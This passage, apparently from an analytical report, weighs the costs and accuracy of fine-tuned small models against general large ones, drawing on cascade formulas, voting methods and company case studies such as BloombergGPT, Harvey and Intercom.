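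They seem to have multiplied each model's F1 scores, which gives 0.79 × 0.58 = 0.46 for the specialised model and 0.69 × 0.42 = 0.29 for Gemini. These products almost exactly match the reported gain, which implies about 46 and 28 successful documents. The same calculation reproduces their cryptocurrency result, a gain of 112% over Grok-4.

Multiplying two F1 scores does not give a success rate, because F1 is not the probability that a model handles a document correctly. It also counts many failures twice. In the test, the models chose only detailed labels, and the researchers worked out the broad category from each one. A model that chose the right detailed label therefore also got the broad category right, and many of the failures in the first step are the same ones that appear in the third. If the two sets of failures overlapped completely, the advantage would be the ratio of the detailed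 scores, which is 38% instead of 64%.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The labels favour the specialised model because they follow RegGenome's own scheme, and analysts trained in that scheme decided the right answers. The prompt told the models to choose the label that best represented a provision's purpose "as interpreted by the analysts". The specialised model had seen enough of the analysts' decisions, perhaps thousands, to learn their habits, while the general models had only the definitions. The prompt also gave conflicting advice by telling the models to prefer the broader of two overlapping labels in most cases, but to avoid general labels when a specific one fitted.

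The result is still useful to RegGenome, whose customers buy labels that follow its scheme, but the 16-point lead reflects knowledge of the company's conventions as well as skill at reading regulations. The researchers also do not report how often two analysts agree with each other. If trained analysts often choose different labels, a score of 0.58 may be close to the best any model could achieve.

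The general models might have learned some of those conventions from labelled examples, which the prompt left out. Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli (2026) tested this in *IntLawNER* on a related task, finding and classifying references to treaties, court cases and other legal sources in international legal texts. A fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 0.849. With definitions alone, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.793 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.723. With five hand-picked examples, they scored 0.873 and 0.871.

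That test had only seven labels, which helped the general models. Five examples could illustrate most of the difficult distinctions, which would not be possible with 164 labels. The answer key also probably favours Opus 4.6, which drafted the labels that people then corrected. The reviewer accepted 89.6% of those drafts unchanged. GPT-5.5 did not have this advantage and still scored 0.861.

Examples can lower accuracy, as they did in *LAMUS* (2026), a study that sorted sentences from US court decisions. The accuracy of SaulLM-7B, a small legal model, fell from 52% to 22%. For Llama 3 8B, a small general model, adding more examples did not restore the lost accuracy. These models are much weaker than the ones in the white paper, so the result is only a reason to test examples before relying on them.

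In experiments by Šuppa and Kopčan, software that searched for better-worded questions closed a median 72% of Jev's gap. If a similar effort did as much for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 16-point gap between it and the specialised model would shrink to about 4.5 points. If review time fell in proportion, the specialised model would save about $100 in analyst time per 713 pages instead of $360. The $12,600 spent on labels would then be recovered after about 77,000 pages instead of 24,000.

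### Retests and similar studies

No replication of the white paper, and no retest with 2026 models, appears to have been published. Outsiders can download Mistral 3 Instruct and check the baseline, but the training pages are RegGenome's property. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop nevertheless expect their findings to hold for other high-stakes work with structured language, such as clinical coding and environmental compliance. (They also argue that the advantage will last as general models improve.)

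Two studies from May 2026 reach a similar conclusion to the white paper and share its main weakness, which is that the people who built the winning model also built the test. *FinGuard* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters detected breaches of Chinese financial rules better than much larger general models. The approach also worked on individual institutions' policies that were not in the training data, using only the policy text. If this result holds elsewhere, an organisation could avoid some of the cost of new labels when its rules change.

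*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) tested how accurately language models sorted 1,000 documents into seven categories, such as medical records and passwords. A fine-tuned version of Qwen 3.5 27B was right 95.0% of the time, while the commercial models scored between 75.4% and 79.9% with the same prompt. Qwen scored 86.3% without fine-tuning. A free 27-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be generally better at this task than the leading commercial ones, so the shared prompt, which Dobrovolskyi did not adapt to each model, probably lowered their scores. Fine-tuning improved Qwen's own score by about 9 points, roughly half of its final lead over the commercial models.

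## Splitting the work between small and large models

An organisation can use a small model for easy documents and pay for a large model only on the rest. In a cascade, the small model processes every document first, and software passes a document to the large model if the small model's confidence in its answer is low. A router is a program that picks one model for each document before any model has produced an answer.

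If p_d is the deferral rate, the share of documents that go to the large model, the run costs are:

**cascade: c = c_small + p_d × c_large**

**router: c = c_router + (1 − p_d) × c_small + p_d × c_large**

According to Zellinger and Thomson, the router is typically a language model with fewer than a billion parameters, so its cost is negligible. At December 2026 prices, the example job costs 0.105 cents with GPT-6 Luna and 4.2 cents with Claude Opus 5.5. If a fifth of the documents go to Opus, the cascade costs 0.945 cents a document and the router 0.924. The cascade runs both models on the hard documents, but Luna's fee is too small for that to matter. The extra delay may matter more, since those documents wait for two answers.

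Either system saves about 3.3 cents a document compared with using Opus for everything. If each error costs $10, an error rate a third of a percentage point higher would cancel that saving, so the choice depends mainly on accuracy.

### How often a cascade is wrong

Zellinger and Thomson give this formula for a cascade's error rate:

**e_cascade = (1 − p_d) × e_small + p_d × e_large + Cov(D, E_large) − Cov(D, E_small)**

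D marks the documents that the cascade passes on to the large model, and E_small and E_large mark the documents that each model gets wrong. The first two terms give the error rate if the cascade chose which documents to pass on at random. The other two are covariances between deferral and error. Cov(D, E_small) is the share of documents that the cascade passes on and the small model gets wrong, minus the share expected by chance. The larger it is, the better the small model's confidence scores identify its errors.

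Suppose the small model gets 70 of 1,000 letters wrong, the large model gets 50 wrong, and the cascade passes 200 letters to the large model. If those 200 were chosen at random, they would include about 14 of the small model's 70 errors. If choosing them by confidence score picks out 35 errors instead, the small model's covariance is 3.5% − 1.4%, or 2.1 percentage points. Assume for now that the large model is wrong on 5% of whatever letters it receives, so its covariance is zero. The cascade's error rate is then 5.6% + 1.0% − 2.1%, or 4.5%.

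Only the number of errors identified using the confidence scores varies in the table. The last column is the run cost plus the cost of errors at $10 each. The run cost uses the fees of 3 cents and 0.1 cents from the letter-sorting example.

| Small model's errors among the 200 passed on | Errors in the 800 it keeps | Large model's errors in the 200 | Cascade error rate | Cost per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
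| 7 of 70 | 63 | 10 | 7.3% | 73.7 cents |
| 14 of 70 (chance) | 56 | 10 | 6.6% | 66.7 cents |
| 35 of 70 | 35 | 10 | 4.5% | 45.7 cents |
| 70 of 70 | 0 | 10 | 1.0% | 10.7 cents |

The large model alone costs 53 cents a letter and the small one alone 70.1 cents. The run cost is 0.7 cents in every row, so the rows differ only because of how well the confidence scores separate the small model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the first row the small model is most confident where it is wrong, and adding a large model gives worse results than using the small model alone.

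Letters that are hard for one model are often hard for the other. If 30 of the large model's 50 errors are in the letters passed on, the third row's error rate rises from 4.5% to 6.5%, which is worse than using the large model alone. Zellinger and Thomson found that this second covariance was much smaller than the first in practice, but an organisation should check it on its own documents.

A cascade gives the same answers as the large model alone on the letters the small model passes to the large one. The cascade is therefore more accurate only if the small model makes fewer errors on the letters it keeps than the large model would. An organisation can count both models' errors on those letters from the labelled cases it used to compare the models.

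### One large model against three cascades

Zellinger and Thomson tested cascades on the hardest questions in their mathematics benchmark. The first stage was Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B or GPT-4.1, and the second was always Qwen3 235B. For a confidence score, they had the first model estimate the probability that its answer was right. They used 250 questions to set the threshold for passing a question to the second model and another 250 to measure the results.

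Qwen3 alone generally did better than a cascade once an error cost more than 10 cents. Putting a price on delay favoured the cascades, because their first-stage models answered faster. The threshold rose to $10 an error when a minute of waiting cost 50 cents, and to $1,000 when a minute cost $10.

The 10-cent figure does not apply directly to a cascade that starts with a small model. All three first-stage models were too big to run on a single ordinary processor, and Qwen3 was cheap, at $0.88 per million output tokens. If it wrote 5,000 tokens per answer, each answer cost 0.44 cents, so a cascade could save at most that much per question. At 10 cents an error, one extra mistake in 23 questions would cancel the saving. In the example with Luna and Opus 5.5, the saving is more than seven times as large, so the same loss of accuracy would outweigh it only if each error cost more than about 75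 cents, which is still less than most office mistakes cost to correct.

The cascade with Llama 3.1 405B as its first stage did much better than the others. It beat Qwen3 alone in most of the cases Zellinger and Thomson considered, including errors costing as much as $10,000. At that price, a single extra error in 250 questions would add $40 to the average cost of a question, so the cascade can hardly have made more errors than Qwen3. Used alone, Llama 3.1 405B did worse than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Zellinger and Thomson attribute the cascade's result to Llama 3.1 405B's confidence scores, which identified its errors better than the other two first-stage models' scores identified theirs.

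One weakness of the result is that Llama 3.1 405B also graded every model's answers. If it tended to approve its own wrong answers both when checking itself and when grading, its confidence scores would look better than they were. Zellinger and Thomson think the effect is limited, because the model had the correct answer when grading but not when checking itself. An organisation choosing a first-stage model should still compare candidates by how many of their errors fall among their least confident answers, as well as by accuracy.

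### Published savings from cascades and routers

Cascades of language models go back at least to *FrugalGPT* (Chen et al., 2023). Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, summarise its result as accuracy approaching the best model's at about 98% lower cost. A small loss of accuracy can outweigh that saving. On the example job, 98% of Opus 5.5's fee is 4.1 cents, but if each error costs $10, a cascade that is half a percentage point less accurate than the best model adds an average of 5 cents per job in errors.

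Sharma and Mehta recommend using small models by default, with a large one in reserve. In their design, the software accepts a small model's answer if the model's uncertainty is low and the answer passes automatic checks. Otherwise, a second small model tries to repair the answer, and the request goes to the large model only if the repair fails. They propose judging such systems by cost per successful task, but they count a task as successful if the output has the right format and the resulting software call runs without an error, so an invoice with the wrong amount in the right field would pass. Their table of savings shows a cascade costing 0.18 times as much as a large model alone, but the table contains "representative" values that readers are meant to replace with their own measurements.

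LiteLLM, which supplies software that sends requests to different models, published a test of two versions of its own router on the same 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work done by typing commands into a computer. The newer version solved 14 tasks at 70 cents per solved task, and the older one solved 11 at $1.28. The three-task difference could easily be chance. The cost difference is easier to explain, because the newer router switched models less often and so read more of its input from the cache, 87% against 82%.

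*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, published by O'Reilly on 4 December 2026, reports matching a leading model on a banking benchmark for 7% of what that model costs to run. Nambiar (2026) observed that the same prompt can cause different failures in different models, so he adapted the instructions to each one. In one configuration, he also routed difficult situations to a larger model. He measured success on tasks held back from the tuning, and the full cost of the model calls, at three budget settings. Because much of the work goes into the prompts, this design resembles the search for better questions that closed most of Jev's gap in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests.

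The 7% excludes developer time. On the example job with Opus 5.5, a 93% saving is worth 3.9 cents a document. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends 40 hours adapting the instructions, the organisation must process about 100,000 documents to recover the $4,000. It may also have to repeat some of the work when a supplier withdraws one of the models.

Nambiar's method also needs a way to tell which runs succeeded. Benchmarks include one, and so do some jobs, such as processing payments, which either reconcile or do not. In other jobs, such as filing letters, somebody has to label the outcomes. An organisation could also use those labels to fine-tune a small model, so the labelling cost does not favour either approach.

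### Errors over many steps

The formulas so far treat each document as one call to a model. Software agents may make dozens or hundreds of calls to finish one task, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If each step is right with probability p and the steps fail independently, the chance of getting all n steps right is:

**chance of an error-free task = pⁿ**

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without an error only 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate per step tenfold, to 0.1%, raises that to about 90%.

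This calculation can be too pessimistic. An agent may recover from a mistake, for example when a command fails and it tries another. Failures may also overlap, as in the three-step regulatory workflow, where multiplying the scores counted many of the same failures twice. But a wrong figure that no software rejects will be carried into all the later steps.

### Small models for the simple steps

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues for small models because most of an agent's steps are simple. An agent's designers write long prompts to confine a general model to each step, so they pay for a wide range of abilities and then suppress most of them. Belcak and colleagues think a small model fine-tuned on the simple steps would be enough for them, and the agent could still call a large model for open conversation or difficult reasoning.

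They also argue that a small model trained on a single answer layout should make fewer formatting mistakes than a general model that knows many. An agent's software expects each answer in one exact layout, and an occasional answer in another layout breaks the program. This argument is somewhat weaker now that the software that runs a model can block any token that would break the layout. Sharma and Mehta recommend this for small models, but it works for large ones too.

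How much of an agent's work could move is less certain. Belcak and colleagues examined three free agent programs and estimated the share of calls that specialised small models could handle reliably:

| Agent | What it does | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates the roles in a software company | 60% |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows across other services | 40% |
| Cradle | Operates ordinary programs from screenshots | 70% |

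They judged that small models could write routine code, fill in message templates and repeat learned sequences of clicks, but kept large models for designing software, debugging and dealing with unexpected screens. They based this on reading how the programs work, and nobody tested it by replacing the calls. The evidence is better for single steps. For example, Gibson and Elmalaha report in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* that a fine-tuned model with 2 billion effective parameters at Airbnb matched leading models at screening content for one policy, at roughly 1% of the cost.

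Even if the estimate of 60% is correct, splitting the work may not save money, because errors on the simple steps compound too. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each the size of the example job, and Opus 5.5 gets 99.9% of them right. It finishes 90% of tasks without an error, at $4.20 per task. Moving 60 steps to Luna saves $2.46 per task. If Luna gets 99% of those steps right, only 53% of tasks finish without an error, and the split saves money only if a failed task costs less than about $6.50. When failures cost more than that, the small model has to be nearly as reliable as the large one on the steps it takes over.

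#### Rereading and switching

Most of an agent's bill is for input. Mane (2026) explains in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* that each step resends the instructions, tool descriptions and conversation so far, along with the latest result. He cites data from the company Vantage that put input at about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session. Mane, who runs his own agents on three tiers of model, concludes that the useful question is which model each step needs to go to.

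Moving a long task from one model to another can cost more than it saves, because the new model cannot use the old one's cache. Suppose an agent has built up 100,000 tokens of history on Claude Opus 5.5. Rereading them from the cache, at a tenth of the input price, costs 4 cents a step. Claude Sonnet 5.5 would reread them for 2 cents, but storing them for the first time costs 25 cents. Counting only the savings on rereading, the switch takes about eleven further steps to pay for itself, and a router that switches models every few steps never recovers the cost. A step that needs only a short extract from the history, such as reformatting one result, avoids the problem.

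In a test by Workloft, a small firm that runs its own agents, the saving from switching to a cheaper model partway through a job depended heavily on where the hard steps fell. *The handoff that saved 3%, not 30%* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) calculates what 20 logged jobs of 25 to 97 steps would have cost if a cheaper model had taken over after planning. The jobs had cost $109 on Claude Opus 4.8, and running every later step on a cheaper model would have cut that by 43% to 62%. But 38% of those later steps showed signs of difficulty, such as an error or a newly discovered file, and every job had a hard step well after the handover. Returning the job to Opus at such moments would have reduced the saving to between 2.5% and 3.6%.

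Five days later the firm reported a 93% saving from the opposite arrangement, in which a job starts on a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after repeated failures. Alfred and Bob's *Cheap-to-Opus handoff* (2026) puts the cost per job at $2.74 instead of $41.09, with no loss of quality. The figure comes from repricing logged steps that the cheap model did not perform, so the log could not show its failures, and the claim about quality is an assumption. On batches of separate items, the same calculation showed success falling by 63 to 77 percentage points, because trouble with one item does not predict trouble with the next. Most paperwork consists of separate items, so an organisation should choose the model for each document individually.

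### A million steps without an error

Voting can make a cheap model reliable enough for a very long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, researchers at the IT services company Cognizant used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. In each call, the researchers gave the model only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. These short prompts kept the fee low and left out history that could confuse the model.

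For each move, the software collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. If p is the chance that a single answer is right, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the chance that the vote picks the right move is:

**1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)**

Suppose a model is wrong on 0.2% of moves. Without voting, it would make its first mistake after about 500 moves on average. With a lead of two votes, the chance of completing all million moves is 1.5%. A lead of three raises that chance to 99%, takes one more vote per move and increases the fee by about half. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per move.

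The expected cost is roughly:

**cost = number of steps × fee per call × k ÷ (2p − 1)**

This explains why GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest expected cost of the commercial models. Less accurate models need a larger k on every move, and more accurate ones cost more per move. Even a reasoning model that never made a mistake would have cost more in total than GPT-4.1 mini with its votes. The free model gpt-oss-20B, which has 20 billion parameters and can run on one processor, had the lowest projected cost overall. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini instead because OpenAI's service was more dependable over millions of calls, and GPT-4.1 mini completed the puzzle without an error.

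They also threw away any answer that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format, instead of repairing it. About one in 1,000 answers of ordinary length was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those longer than about 700 tokens. This filtering also made the first two votes on a move less likely to both be wrong.

That last effect matters because voting works only if errors are mostly independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, though, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Suppose a task contains one step on which the model is right only 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer on that step just 23% of the time, compared with 40% for asking once, and the chance of completing the whole task falls from 99% to 23%.

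Office tasks contain many such steps, and Qwen3.8-27B failed some of Li, Ko and colleagues' business tasks on all 20 attempts. A model that misunderstands how a company codes its invoices will make the same mistake in every vote. The puzzle also avoided two difficulties that an organisation would face. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan, and they knew the right move at every step, so they could measure p in advance. (Ordinary software can solve the puzzle directly, as they acknowledge, but their aim was to test reliability.)

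For short answers such as a date or an account code, voting is still cheap to try. Three calls to Luna cost 0.32 cents on the example job, a thirteenth of the price of one Opus 5.5 call. The votes can also serve as the confidence signal in a cascade, with the large model taking only the documents on which they differ. This would miss errors on which all three calls agree, so the organisation would first have to measure how many there are on labelled cases.

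### Adding structure instead of size

Ordinary software can take over part of a task, leaving the model less to get wrong. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) tested this on handover notes between workers in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*. Thirteen students each spent ten minutes on a computer game loosely based on a hospital ward, fetching medicines and carrying messages for five patients, and then wrote a handover report. The game's log was accurate but did not include what the patients had said. The students' reports covered these conversations but often contained wrong names and places.

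The researchers combined the student's report with the log in two ways. The simple method gave both to a model with one prompt. The structured method used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheaper general model, to rewrite the student's report as short statements in a fixed form. Software then compared most of these with the log, marked contradictions and removed facts that later events had made out of date. The model wrote the final report from what remained. The researchers scored each report by how much searching it would save the next worker and how much its false statements would cause.

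With GPT-4.1 mini, the two methods saved about the same amount of searching, but the structured reports scored 46 for misinformation and the single-prompt reports 180. The researchers then gave the single prompt to GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer reasoning model. The table shows the median total burden on the next worker in the study's own units, with misinformation given triple weight. Lower is better.

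| Model | One prompt | Structured process |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 773 | 370 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 203 | 233 |

GPT-4.1 mini with the structured process came within 7.5 units of Terra with one prompt on searching spared, a small difference given that its typical report saved 549 units. The comparison on misinformation was inconclusive. The structured process closed about 70% of the gap in total cost, although this figure depends on the weight of three that the researchers chose. Terra did not benefit from the structured process.

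The test is small, and Bishop and colleagues say the comparison with Terra suggests but does not prove that the two are equivalent. Nobody took over a game using the reports, so the saved effort is an estimate. GPT-4.1 mini also extracted the facts used in the scoring, though people checked a sample.

A structured process also has a fixed cost. Bishop and colleagues wrote rules for this game, such as that a patient who has received a medicine no longer needs it, and another job would need its own rules. An engineer who spends two weeks writing and testing them at $100 an hour would cost $8,000. Using Luna instead of Opus 5.5 saves at most 4.1 cents per document on the example job, so the organisation would need to process almost 200,000 documents to recover the money, and more if the structured process makes several calls per document.

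## How long a specialised model keeps its advantage

The fixed cost per task, F/N, depends on how long a specialised model stays in use. In the letter-sorting example, the model cost $50,000 and saved 12.8 cents a letter compared with the large general model. At 30,000 letters a month, the fixed cost is 6.9 cents a letter if the organisation keeps the model for 24 months, but 27.8 cents, more than twice the saving, if it drops the model after six. The organisation has to use the model for about 13 months to break even.

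A specialised model's useful life can end when a general model becomes more accurate, when a general model becomes so cheap that the specialised one no longer saves money, or when the work changes. An organisation that rents a fine-tuned model also loses it when the provider withdraws it.

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a finance model with 50.6 billion parameters. Bloomberg trained it from scratch on a mix of financial documents and general text. According to the company's paper, *BloombergGPT* (2023), training took about 53 days on 512 A100 processors, or roughly 650,000 processor-hours. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on an open alternative, estimated the cost at $2.67 million and warned that such a model could quickly go out of date and would be expensive to retrain.

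Bloomberg's researchers compared the model with three older open models on five public financial tests, and it came first on four. They left out the small custom models that others had built for those tests, because the test conditions differed. By July, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had reported GPT-4's scores on the same tasks and included the custom models. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of right answers.

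| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Questions about earnings reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 scored higher than BloombergGPT on four of the five tests, although the conditions were not identical. Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper because the public had no access to the model. Their headline data had six categories and Bloomberg's had nine, so the four-point gap on that test means little. On the earnings questions, GPT-4 led by 33 points even though the conditions favoured BloombergGPT. Bloomberg's researchers gave their model the correct answers to the earlier questions in each conversation, while GPT-4 had to rely on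 its own answers.

The cheap models trained on labelled examples of each test beat BloombergGPT on all five tests, and they clearly beat GPT-4 on headlines and names. But their advantage depended on training with similar text. The best model on names, a simple statistical tagger, scored 83 after training on similar agreements and 17 after training on general text.

BloombergGPT's lead on the public tests cost millions of dollars and lasted only a few months. The comparison does not cover Bloomberg's private tests. On one of these, which involved judging the sentiment of news about companies, BloombergGPT scored 80 and the best older model scored 21. GPT-4 may or may not have closed that gap.

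### A legal model overtaken, then rebuilt

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, began with a model that OpenAI had customised for it. OpenAI reported that lawyers preferred this model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. In August 2024, Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) reported that the company's own models were still well ahead of public ones on its test of legal tasks. Less than nine months later, Harvey (2025) announced that seven models now beat that original system, though they had some specialised help because Harvey had adapted them to its own software. It also began sending work to models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. By February 2026, the leading general models had improved from 60% to 90% on the test, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026).

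Renting those models was expensive. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026, which means it spent $1.50 to deliver each dollar of revenue. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model called Tenet on Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Tenet may not have caused the recovery, because Harvey describes it as a research preview that still has to move into production.

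The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* points out that owning a model turns a variable cost into a fixed one. Harvey used about 150 of NVIDIA's B300 processors for two months. At $5.45 an hour per processor, Sarı's median for the newest cards, that comes to about $1.2 million, excluding pay for the experts who helped write and check the training tasks. Tenet completes almost twice as many tasks as the original Kimi K3 on Harvey's own benchmark of long legal assignments, a gain of 9 percentage points. Fireworks AI's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work* reports that each task costs $5.92 to run, up from $5.62 before training.

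If each extra completed task saves a lawyer an hour worth $200, the 9-point gain is worth $18 a task, and Harvey would recover the $1.2 million after about 68,000 tasks. Harvey would need to run 2,800 tasks a month if Tenet lasts two years, and more than 11,000 a month if it lasts six months.

### Customer service, finance and coding

Lease End, which helps customers finance the purchase of cars they have been leasing, gave up a fine-tuned model that was cheap to run. The model sorted customers' text messages into six categories, such as whether to call now or later. *Your Fine-Tuned Model Is Tech Debt* (Bjornn, 2026) describes what went wrong. Bjornn, the company's senior data scientist, had championed fine-tuning. When a customer answered "Sounds good" to an appointment on Thursday, the system called at once. To fix such a mistake, the team had to gather or generate examples, label them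 by hand, retrain the model and test it. Training took about an hour, but the whole repair took about a week, and the new version often brought back an older mistake.

The team moved to better general models and put the rules in written instructions, which cut a repair to less than an hour. The fee per message rose, but the total cost fell. A week-long repair by one engineer at $100 an hour would cost $4,000. With one such repair and 90,000 messages a month, that adds 4.4 cents a message, slightly more than Claude Opus 5.5 charges for the example job. Bjornn also reports better accuracy, but gives no figures, and the team rebuilt the whole workflow at the same time.

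Intercom moved the other way, from a general model to a specialised one. Its customer service agent, Fin, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0. Fin's *General intelligence isn’t the bottleneck* reports that the team tested Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 as they came out, and none did better on Fin's task. In March 2026 the company replaced Sonnet with Apex 1.0, which it had trained from an open model. According to company figures in Open Source For You's *Intercom Beats Frontier AI With Open-Weights Post-Training*, Apex resolved 73.1% of customers' problems, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 and 69.6% for Sonnet 4.6. The company has since trained Apex 2.0 from a stronger base model with new data, and Fin claims it achieves 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than the first version.

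All these results come from the vendor, and staying ahead takes a large staff. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* mentions a 60-person AI group and almost 2 million resolved problems a week. A lead of two percentage points in resolution rate is worth about 55,000 resolutions a week, or $2.8 million a year at the 99 cents Fin charged per resolution at launch. At $200,000 per person, the group would cost $12 million a year. The extra resolutions alone would not pay for it, so its value also depends on lower running costs, which the company has not published, and on the group's other work.

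According to the podcast Chain of Thought, Intercom was spending $250,000 a month on GPT to summarise conversations, and saved almost all of it by switching to a fine-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Intercom's product page now puts the summariser's saving over leading models at 12.5%. Neither source explains the difference. The two figures may use different baselines, or the price of general models may have fallen.

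In finance, the hedge fund Bridgewater fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to judge which documents matter to its investors. Hedge Fund Alpha reports that the model was right 84.7% of the time on six tasks, against 78.2% for GPT-5.5, the best general model in the test. PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street’s Own Data Just Beat GPT* reports that it cost 13.8 times less per task to run. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the figures come from an internal evaluation. Bridgewater's research partner, Thinking Machines Lab, sells the training service used in the study. The study appeared in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, so the lead has not been tested against a newer generation of models.

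The software company C3 AI fine-tunes coding models because its private programming system does not appear in public training data. Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues (2026), in *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models*, argue that general models can make up for this with tools and searches, but often too slowly and expensively to be practical. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that with document search alone, 11% of answers passed the company's coding test. With agents and tools, the leading models reached about 60% but took roughly two minutes to respond.

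*Small but mighty* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of a *Financial Times* article, distinguishes models for a whole profession, which larger general models often overtake quickly, from models trained on one firm's private judgements, which may keep their lead for longer. This distinction fits most of these cases. The medical and financial models that lost to general ones in earlier tests belong to the first group. The second group is weaker evidence for small models than it seems, because Tenet and Bridgewater's model were both built from large open models that need many processors. Intercom's summariser is the clearest example of a small model in that group.

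### When the work changes or the provider leaves

Regulatory changes can make a specialised model less valuable even if no rival has overtaken it. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop cite industry estimates of more than 60,000 regulatory updates a year in financial services, and they note that a significant update can require a new set of labels. If a fifth of the 164 anti-money-laundering labels changed, the organisation would have to replace roughly a fifth of its training examples. This would cost about $2,500, based on the earlier estimate of $12,600 for the full set.

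A provider can also retire a specialised model or stop customers from training new ones. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped organisations from training new fine-tuned models if they had not used one in the previous 60 days. Moving to another provider can delay the loss. Microsoft offered to keep fine-tuning GPT-4o after April 2026, when it expected to be the only provider doing so, but planned to retire fine-tuned versions of the August 2024 model on 31 March 2027. An organisation that hosts its own model has no retirement date imposed by a provider.

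### The five reasons for a lasting lead

Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop acknowledge the worry that general models will overtake a custom one before it has paid off. They give five reasons why specialisation will last:

1. Large models' answers contain unavoidable randomness.
2. Providers change rented models without announcing it.
3. Differences in hardware and processing make results hard to reproduce.
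4. Benchmark scores improve more than performance on real work.
5. Open small models are catching up with rented large ones, so specialised models can start from better foundations.

The first three concern stability and control rather than accuracy. They don't justify specialising either, because ordinary hosted models were as stable as the specialised one in the researchers' tests when run without reasoning. An organisation that needs reproducible answers can host a general open model and avoid most of the fixed cost.

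Evidence on the fourth reason is mixed. Intercom's tests support it, since three newer Claude models did not improve on Sonnet 4.0. Harvey's experience goes against it, because general models improved greatly on a test that lawyers designed around real work. The reason holds for tasks that no longer benefit from more general ability, and an organisation can only find out by testing whether its own task is one of them.

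Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but it cites a similar figure from the research group Epoch AI. An organisation with good labelled data can therefore retrain each better open model on that data, as Intercom did with Apex 2.0. The estimate describes the best open models, most of which are too large for one processor, so it is weaker evidence of how quickly small ones improve.

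A newer base model is not always better. Before fine-tuning, Mistral 3.2 scored 0.34 on the anti-money-laundering labels, compared with 0.31 for the older Mistral 3 that RegGenome had used, but on the cryptocurrency labels it scored 0.28 compared with 0.30. It also cost $1.45 a run instead of 26 cents, probably because one of the programs that speed up processing did not yet support it. Bjornn found that even versions of a model from the same provider needed different training data, and his team kept its old model because switching was too costly.

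### What retraining costs

When the labels already exist, most of the cost of retraining is an engineer's time. The table shows estimated costs for the anti-money-laundering job. Pages cost $2.78 each to label, as before, an H100 costs $3.92 an hour, and an engineer costs $100 an hour. The hours are assumptions, and the figure of 100 processor-hours is deliberately high.

| Item | First build | Retraining |
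|---|---|---|
| Labels for about 4,500 training pages | $12,600 | $0 |
| Labels for 713 test pages | $1,980 | $0 |
| 100 processor-hours | $392 | $392 |
| Engineer, 80 hours then 40 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $22,972 | $4,392 |

Retraining a specialised model costs about a fifth as much as building it. Some labels will need correcting, and Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes a way to limit the cost. The researchers trained a model on labels from non-experts, ran it on the same examples, and sent experts only those where the model and the labellers disagreed. This misses labelling mistakes that the model has learned to repeat.

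The next table spreads these costs over two years at 10,000 pages a month, or 240,000 pages.

| What happens over 24 months | Total fixed cost | F/N |
|---|---|---|
| The first model lasts all 24 months | $22,972 | 9.6 cents |
| Retraining every 6 months with the same labels | $36,148 | 15.1 cents |
| A complete rebuild every 6 months | $91,888 | 38.3 cents |

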